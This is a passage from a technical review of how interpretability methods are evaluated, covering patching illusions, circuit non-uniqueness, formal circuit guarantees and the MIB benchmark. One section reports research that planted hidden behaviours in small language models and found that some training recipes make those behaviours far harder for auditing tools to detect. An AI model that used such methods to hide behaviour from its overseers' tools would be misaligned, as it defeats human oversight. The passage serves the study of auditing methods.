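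Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used an automatic search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the original patch could credit the layer with a role it does not have when the model runs normally.

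Checking that the patch is no larger than a natural change would not catch this, because an edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two runs, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. In the three-unit network, the edit is (2, 2, 0) and the natural difference is (4, 0, 4).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects reflect how networks represent information across many neurons, and that the test for illusions would also reject h3. Removing the part of h3's direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 looks illusory too.

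That calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, whereas Wu and colleagues claim that it would make the discrepancy larger. The test still doesn't separate the two cases, because the disputed direction also gives 5 after the same treatment.

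Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this toy network, because rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles. They consider it more meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while they got interchange intervention accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another language model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several components may share a signal, so changing one of them can matter without reversing the answer. That is a good reason to take a 46.7% reduction seriously, but it does not explain why patching the whole layer had the opposite effect. For a benchmark of how a network normally works, this contrast is a reason to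 doubt the layer's role, which an evaluator could check if the mechanism had been planted.

### Backups that hide the damage

Backup components can cause the opposite error by making an important component look irrelevant. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, who found that later components in a language model can become active when an earlier one is ablated.

Backups can also inflate faithfulness. In the GPT-2 small example from Gong and colleagues, a circuit containing the whole model except the three name-writing heads would recover about 89% of the margin, because the backup heads compensate. This is close to the 87% reported for the published circuit, although the two figures come from different ablations. A reader could not tell from the high score that the circuit lacks three heads the model normally uses.

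Evaluators could look for this by recording the activity of a circuit's components in the intact network and during the faithfulness test. If a head becomes much more active only after the ablation, the test may be measuring a backup mechanism. The increase doesn't prove this, since unnatural replacement values can also change a head's activity.

### What a proof guarantees

All these scores come from a limited sample of prompts and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous range. It uses neural network verification, in which a program searches for a proof that every input in a stated region satisfies a condition.

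Their input guarantee fixes the replacement values outside the circuit and varies the input. If C is the circuit, N the full network and α the fixed replacements, it requires

‖C(z; outside = α) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a stated distance of a chosen example, where δ is the largest permitted difference in output. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to bound the difference.

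The patching guarantee keeps the chosen examples fixed and varies the replacements. The outputs must stay within δ for every set of outside signals that the network can produce on inputs from a stated region. The verifier can also check both guarantees together.

The table compares circuits found by testing on sampled inputs to those found by requiring proof that the input guarantee holds. The components are neurons for the digit images and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other images.

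| Images | Sampled circuits that meet the guarantee | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits met the guarantee by construction and needed only slightly more components. The sampling method took less than a second on average. In a separate test of the patching guarantee, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with average replacements met it, depending on the images.

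A search that tries removing one component at a time can keep unnecessary ones. Suppose a network combines x2, x1 and x1 with "exclusive or", so the two copies of x1 cancel and the output is x2. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct, so the search keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search leaves no removable group of components if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Requiring both guarantees ensures this under certain conditions on the regions and on how signals can combine.

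The proofs cover neighbourhoods of chosen images in small vision models, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest modern networks. Even a proof covering every input would only establish that the outputs stay close under the stated replacements.

The two-copy system shows why the choice of replacements matters. The circuit with A and B meets the input guarantee exactly on all four inputs when C is fixed at 0. It fails the patching guarantee because taking C from a run on (1,1) turns Y on when the input is (0,0). In this system, a circuit must include both copies to meet the patching guarantee.

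If Y were the majority vote of three copies, B, C and D, no single copy could change the result. A circuit with A, B and C would meet both guarantees even though it omits D, which connects directly to the output.

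## Can several different mechanisms pass every test?

In the two-copy system, the paths through B and C each give the right outputs on their own. A search for the smallest faithful circuit can therefore return either path, but neither is the whole mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a nearly identical system and proves that preferring smaller circuits doesn't help. Exchanging B and C leaves the system unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rank the two small circuits equally. The preference is even harmful here, because it rules out the correct answer, the complete circuit, which passes the same test.

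The paper describes a test by the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and the measure of error. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D( system's answer to q, e's answer to q ),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The mechanism is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the evaluator has declared not to matter. Explanations that the questions cannot separate form an equivalence class.

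If we test only the value of Y on ordinary inputs, the circuits through B, through C and through both all have zero error. Testing Y when B is forced to 1, the intervention that exposed the rival account, eliminates the circuit without B. Forcing C to 1 eliminates the circuit without C, leaving only the complete one. As long as some allowed explanation fits exactly, adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

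### Counting every explanation of a small network

The two-copy system is redundant by design. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same ambiguity in networks that had learned their own solutions. They trained the networks on logic functions and kept them small enough to search exhaustively.

One study's main example is a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers removed everything outside each possible circuit in turn and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers.

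They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating the result gave the same value as translating first and then applying the gates. A single neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activity is x1 + x2, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 1.5. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

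Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry its variables. They required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They tried two algorithms for "exclusive or". Both passed, and they found 159 ways in total to match the algorithms' variables to neurons.

The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

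These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms because a circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as new. The circuits also only had to match the network on ordinary inputs, so forcing individual neurons to new values would probably eliminate many of them. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they had passed interchange interventions.

Nobody can search a large network this way. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers had only three neurons each.

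### Alternatives in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a group of 12 neurons in small language models. The questions required two steps. In one, a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model had to get to "Simba" first and then to the answer, "Scar". Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activity from a run on a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", into a run on the riddle, and the model then answered "Simba". Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way.

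A few of the 12 neurons were often enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer, and for some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Among the questions where all 12 together had this effect, Yavuz found such pairs of subsets for 3 of 10 with Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 with Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 with Gemma-3-1B. The sample is small, and Yavuz identified the pairs from the models' scores for the two answers without generating text to confirm them. Neurons that can change an answer are also not necessarily part of the mechanism that normally produces it. The results therefore show several ways to control a model but don't establish that it has several complete circuits.

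*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets add up to nearly the same output.

It is less clear whether such circuits are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a discovery method returned different circuits when the inputs varied. The circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the paper treats them as one equivalence class. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Since the two studies varied different things, both could be right. An evaluator who finds two circuits for one behaviour has to test whether they are interchangeable.

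Separate networks can also behave identically while differing internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An evaluator therefore cannot reuse one trained network's answer key for another just because both solve the task.

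### A translation that can match anything

An alignment map translates between a network's internal values and an explanation's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each translated value is a weighted sum of neuron activities, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, on every intervention that swaps in values from other inputs. The proof makes these assumptions:

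- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs exactly the same internal values.
- Every layer has some setting of its values that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network for "exclusive or" merely records which input it received, as a number h that is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1), 2 for (1,0) and 3 for (1,1). It outputs 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5. Consider two proposed explanations:

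- R = x1 OR x2, S = x1 AND x2, and Y = R AND NOT S
- P = x1 AND NOT x2, Q = x2 AND NOT x1, and Y = P OR Q

The experimenter tests the explanation that uses R and S by converting h into R and S, swapping in one value from another input, and converting the result back into a value of h. If the map can be any function, it can return an h between 0.5 and 2.5 when the explanation's answer is 1, and an h outside that range when the answer is 0. The network's output then matches the explanation's answer on every swap. The same method works for P and Q, so both explanations score 100%, even though the network computes none of these four variables.

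Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. One task was to determine whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights. On the task of choosing between names, flexible maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. An untrained model cannot choose the right name, so the ability that the test appeared to detect must have come from the map.

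They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through its training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. A linear map's score followed the model's progress much more closely.

The theorem shows that a matching map exists but not that training will find it. For the task with pairs, one proposed algorithm stored the first item. Its score stayed around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their flexible map.

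### Narrowing the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when researchers have reason to think that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. However, networks seem to encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may add something that the model lacks.

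Evaluators can also require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this problem. If a submission includes a trained map, evaluators should hold out whole categories of input, such as a set of names.

An evaluator can also run the same method on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If b of B untrained networks score at least as well as the real one, then

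p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applied the test to classifiers that predicted whether film reviews were positive from the internal values of BERT, an early language model. These classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but they did not reliably beat classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer.

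In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) would choose the most concise of the faithful explanations, but they acknowledge that what counts as concise depends on the interpreter. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations that make the same predictions. When the predictions differ, as with the small circuits in the two-copy system, choosing between the explanations requires an experiment.

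Researchers could also accept several answers. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. On this view, an explanation only needs to let researchers predict and control the system well enough for their purpose, so whether several answers are acceptable depends on that purpose. For example, someone who trusts the circuit through B and wants to switch Y off would disable B, but Y would stay on.

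### Scoring an ambiguous system

Before accepting submissions, an evaluator should state which differences between mechanisms count. Swapping the names of B and C should not count, nor should replacing a formula with another that always gives the same result. The evaluator should also state the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so there cannot be a unique interpretation across all levels.

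The right level depends on the intended use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests that editing a piece of knowledge requires separating individual variables, while steering a model's behaviour may require identifying only the group of variables that carries a concept.

The evaluator should then search for rival mechanisms that fit the permitted experiments. Suppose contestants in the two-copy system know every formula except the one for Y, which may depend on A, B and C. Ordinary inputs and single ablations together leave 16 possible formulas. Setting B and C together to each of their four combinations, on all inputs, covers every combination of A, B and C, so these four interventions out of 26 leave only one formula. Identifying the formula becomes harder as components receive more signals, because a formula with ten binary inputs has 1,024 combinations to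 cover.

If several mechanisms still pass every test, the evaluator can add interventions that distinguish them, as ReplaySCM's generator does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that evaluators may not know in advance which interventions will do this in a larger network, especially if its redundant paths operate only in some contexts.

When the permitted experiments cannot identify a single mechanism, a method should get credit for reporting this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of one member. A benchmark could let contestants assign a probability to each candidate and give them a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability they assigned to the true mechanism. After single ablations, a contestant who spreads probability evenly over the 16 formulas gets a penalty of 4 bits. One who puts all the probability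 on a single formula gets no penalty if it is right and an unlimited penalty if it is wrong, so a confident guess is unwise without further evidence.

The evaluator can also score the claims that all the candidates share. In all 16 formulas, Y stays on when only one copy, whichever it is, fails on the input (1,1), so a contestant can establish this without knowing the full mechanism.

In a large network, the evaluator's list of rival mechanisms will be incomplete. If a contestant submits a mechanism that isn't on the list, the evaluator should test it before marking it wrong.

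### Matching claims to the evidence

Much of the trouble comes from claiming that a mechanism is unique when the experiment has only shown that it works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes claims about association (two things vary together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactuals (on this particular input, the output would have been different). Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support the next. The table applies these distinctions to B.

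| Observation | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| B equals Y on every ordinary input | B predicts Y | B affects Y |
| Forcing B to 1 switches Y on | B can switch Y on | B is the only route to Y |
| On (1,1), setting B to 0 leaves Y on | B is not necessary here while C works | B does nothing |
| On (1,1) with C held at 0, setting B to 0 switches Y off | B is necessary here when C is missing | B is normally necessary |

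The last two rows show why a claim that a component is necessary must specify what happens to the other components. Even when a component is necessary, showing that the mechanism is unique also requires ruling out the alternatives.

In a pilot study for the same paper, researchers compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when a paper called its result "the circuit". The researchers judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely. The figure therefore shows that the wording could mislead readers, not that half the findings are wrong.

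In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers, including the original study of the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small. They checked whether each paper states the assumptions under which its causal claims would follow from its experiments. One such assumption is that a patch does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

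| Question | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, without giving a basis for it; 8 by implication |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its assumptions could fail? | None fully; 3 in part; 7 not at all |
| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no |

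The two papers that separated scores from assumptions both mainly examined how such scores can fail. Lin and Liu conclude that a good score alone does not identify the mechanism.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the audit cannot show how common these omissions are. In their follow-up study, two people coded 30 papers but agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions.

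They also emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would not normally show whether a paper has one. This result therefore adds little to the audit of ten.

Lin and Liu want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or challenge at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. Benchmark organizers could require the same of entrants. Anyone who submitted the circuit through B would then have to state the assumption that no other path carries the signal. They could discover that this is false by setting B to 0 on the input (1,1) and seeing Y stay on.

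## Do results from built systems carry over to ordinarily trained models?

An evaluator who wrote a system's formulas can correct someone who submits the circuit through B. Nobody wrote GPT-2's formulas, so it has no answer key, and benchmark designers can be certain of the mechanism only in artificial systems. Scores on those systems help people who study ordinary models only if the results carry over, and the natural-looking weights of InterpBench's networks do not show that the results carry over.

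### One behaviour, planted in several ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way researchers build a test system strongly affects the scores, so the system's artificiality remains a concern. They studied model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have an odd or unwanted behaviour in order to test tools for detecting it. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

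They used three basic kinds of training:

- Transcript training uses example conversations that show the behaviour.
- Document training uses news articles, advertisements and other texts that convey it indirectly.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the one that shows it.

They applied each of the three kinds to a finished model, once with only relevant data and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, which makes six methods. For the seventh, the integrated method, they altered part of the preference data from OLMo's original training and repeated that stage, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else in that stage. They trained 61 models in total.

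A model that mentions submarines more often is easier to catch, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a model with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the versions showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results, because a language model could sometimes guess the behaviour of the OLMo versions from their ordinary replies.

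One tool tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. An investigator program that did not know the planted behaviour tried to infer it from the oracle's answers, using prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The table gives the average accuracy of these inferences. The "students" are 96 further models, each trained on replies from an altered model of the other type (OLMo or Gemma) until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher.

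| Models | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of models given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that later training on unnatural-sounding text leaves a trace that tools can detect, and that a student model does not inherit this trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary style of reply. They offer this as one possible explanation and did not test it separately.

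The other main tools were activation steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it called the Jacobian lens. In steering, researchers add the average difference between the altered model and the original to the model's internal values, then read what the model writes. The training method that produced the easiest models varied with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. The integrated models were the hardest or nearly the hardest for oracles and steering on every behaviour, but not for the logit lens on Italian food.

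Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. Generating the submarine data differently made the models harder to interpret, even though the behaviour, its strength and the training method stayed the same. Shuffling the order of the data changed little, but the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, which the tools rarely detected anyway.

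The behaviour in all of these models, including the integrated ones, was planted deliberately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 41% or 5% is closer to what an auditor would achieve on a model that acquired its behaviour unintentionally. The base models also have only about a billion parameters, and the integrated method changes a single stage of training. Even so, the results show that a tool's score on one model organism depends partly on the training recipe.

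The answer key here is a behaviour, so the percentages do not apply directly to benchmarks that ask for a graph. But InterpBench has a similar weakness, because all its networks come from versions of one training procedure. A designer could plant the same program in several ways, for example by compiling it with Tracr and by strict training with different settings, then report a method's score on each. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the same for model organisms, and advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful.

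### Scoring circuits without an answer key

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, instead uses mostly ordinarily trained models. It has four tasks: choosing between names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The four ordinarily trained models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. A fifth follows InterpBench's approach and has a known circuit for choosing between names. It is the only model for which the benchmark can compare a submitted circuit with the true one, which it does with AUROC.

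Contestants upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on a private test set. For the name task, the private prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public data, which catches circuits that fit only particular prompts. The models are public, so the test set doesn't hide any interventions.

On the four ordinary models, the benchmark has to rely on faithfulness, despite its weaknesses. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

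f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The replacement signals come from a related prompt, usually with a different answer, and m is the margin between the original prompt's answer and that other answer. Suppose the full network's margin is 4, the empty circuit's is −4 because it gives the other prompt's answer, and the circuit's is 2. Then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

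To avoid depending on one cutoff, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and draws a curve. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit scores well by including components that help the model give the right answer. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a circuit scores well by matching the full model's behavior, so it also needs any components that work against the right answer.

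Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to half the connections, and f reaches 1 only when every connection is restored. The first half of the range then adds 0.5 to CMD, and the second half, where the benchmark interpolates f linearly from 0 to 1, adds 0.25. The total is 0.75, the same as random circuits scored on GPT-2 small.

The calculation also shows that the smallest circuits have little effect on CMD. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the connections and everything from 5% up would have a CMD of about 0.03, close to the best scores on GPT-2 small. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to read would need to look at the left end of the curve itself.

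Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. The version that averages over steps between two inputs had a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 on every combination of task and model, while random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Methods that rank whole components did worse, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. Methods that used the same replacement values as the scoring generally did better than those that used average values, as in the fly-vision networks.

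### Looking for a variable that may not be there

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the part of a language model's activity that corresponds to a particular variable in a causal model of the task, which the organisers propose. For addition, one variable records whether to carry a 1 from the units column. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. Copying the second carry into the first sum changes the causal model's answer from 42 to 32, so copying the matching activity should make the language model answer 32 as well.

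The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which in symbols is

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ over (b, c) in D of 1[ H(b; X ← c) = N(b; Π(X) ← c) ].

D is the set of prompt pairs, H is the causal model, N is the network, X is the variable, and Π(X) is the activity the method assigns to it. The arrow means "takes its value from the run on c", and the bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

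The strongest method was distributed alignment search (DAS). It trains a set of directions in the network's activity so that swapping activity along them has the effect the causal model predicts. The other methods start with ready-made units, such as single neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and learn only which ones to swap. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

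| What the method swaps | Position of the answer, science questions (Gemma-2) | Position of the answer, colour questions (Gemma-2) | Carried 1 (Llama-3.1) | A city's continent (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76 (88) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
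| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Everything at that place | 43 (74) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

(The cities come from RAVEL, an extra dataset that only this track uses. "Neuron" here means one number in the internal values, and principal components are the directions along which those values vary most.)

*MIB* concludes that sparse autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. In these examples, the features are clearly worse on three variables and about equal on the fourth. They came from existing public autoencoders, so the result might not hold for autoencoders trained with these tasks in mind. The success of DAS is less surprising, since it is the only method that uses the causal model to construct its directions rather than just to choose among existing units.

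The low scores for the carried 1 are hard to interpret because the models' true mechanism is unknown. On Gemma-2, every method was at chance, and on Llama-3.1 even DAS did poorly. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may represent it nonlinearly in a way that these methods cannot find. In a network built to use a carry, an evaluator could rule out the first explanation and count the result as a failure of the methods.

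### What the 2025 competition added

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task turned the benchmark into a competition at a yearly workshop on interpreting language models. Four teams entered ten methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries matched or improved on strong earlier methods, but that no circuit method won on both scores.

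The best results on CMD, where lower is better, came from Yaniv Nikankin's team, which resampled the training data and discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Its method scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name task in all four ordinary models, but there was little room to improve because the best earlier scores on that task were already between 0.01 and 0.03. On colour questions in Llama-3.1, the new method scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching.

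Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, got the best results on CPR by combining several methods' scores for each connection. Their strongest entry averaged the scores from four methods and reached 2.43 for the name task on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with gradients averaged between inputs.

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. This can happen because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer. A method's CPR and CMD may also describe different circuits. On the name task with Gemma-2, edge attribution patching with gradients averaged between inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The same circuits cannot have produced both scores, because if f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 must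 be at least 2.20. The method presumably kept only helpful connections for CPR and the strongest connections of either sign for CMD.

One team entered the variable track with two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear steps. On three attributes of cities in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 75%, 58% and 63% accuracy, and the simpler extension averaged 84%, 70% and 72%. On the carried 1, the simpler extension did no better, scoring 53% to DAS's 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may find variables the model doesn't use, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on untrained networks. Running the same extensions on randomised copies of Llama-3.1 would help show how much of the gain comes from the map.

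No circuit method entered in the competition has a reported score on the network with the known circuit, so the competition gives no evidence on whether the methods that improved faithfulness were also better at finding true connections.

This benchmark seems to have had no second competition in 2026 and no later published comparison of leaderboard entries. BlackboxNLP (2026) instead announced a special track on reproducibility, with an accompanying challenge, for its 2026 workshop.

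### When does a failure carry over?

People who build test systems often argue that a method is unlikely to work on a hard system if it fails on an easy one. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for InterpBench, as do Zhong and colleagues for Pando. Whether the argument holds depends on why the method failed.

Some failures carry over because they follow from the logic of the experiment. For example, ablating one component at a time can miss backups in GPT-2 small, just as it misses the copies in a system of four formulas.

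Other failures come from how researchers made the system. For example, the small gradients in InterpBench's networks may explain why plain edge attribution patching did worse there than the version with averaged gradients. On the built network in *MIB*, the plain version has an AUROC of 0.73 and the averaged version 0.71. The weakness therefore did not carry over even to another network built in a similar way, although one network is weak evidence against InterpBench's sixteen.

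Sparse autoencoders are the best example of a method that fails on both built and ordinary models. Their features added nothing to the baseline on Pando's planted rules and did no better than neurons on the ordinary models above. Szablewski and colleagues also tried them on model organisms but found little valid signal, so they left them out of the main results. These studies measured different things. The first two also relied on existing autoencoders, so their poor results may share a cause that better autoencoders would remove.

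Success on a built system is harder to interpret than failure, because it may depend on how the system was built. A tool that identifies a planted behaviour may be detecting traces left by the training that planted it, and a method that reads a variable from a compiled network may work only when each variable has its own dimensions. To test for this, an evaluator has to change how the system is built while keeping the planted mechanism the same.

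### Do the rankings agree?

A benchmark of built networks can help researchers choose a method if the method that does best on it also does best on ordinarily trained networks, even when the absolute scores differ. Good evidence of transfer would be a set of methods that rank in about the same order on several networks of each kind.

No study seems to have set out to test this, but the results in *MIB* allow a rough check for the name task. *MIB* scores the network with the known circuit by AUROC, where higher is better, and the ordinary models by CMD, where lower is better.

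| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, values from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients, between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
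| Averaged gradients, between internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes (similarity of signals, no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching, which measures the effect of every connection directly, did best of all on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit, where it scored 0.28. *MIB* notes that exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. However, too few examples would normally pull a score towards 0.5, the score for a random ranking. Reversing exact patching's ranking would give 0.72, so something systematic probably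 went wrong.

The next table gives the rank correlations that follow from these scores, leaving out the random circuits.

| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

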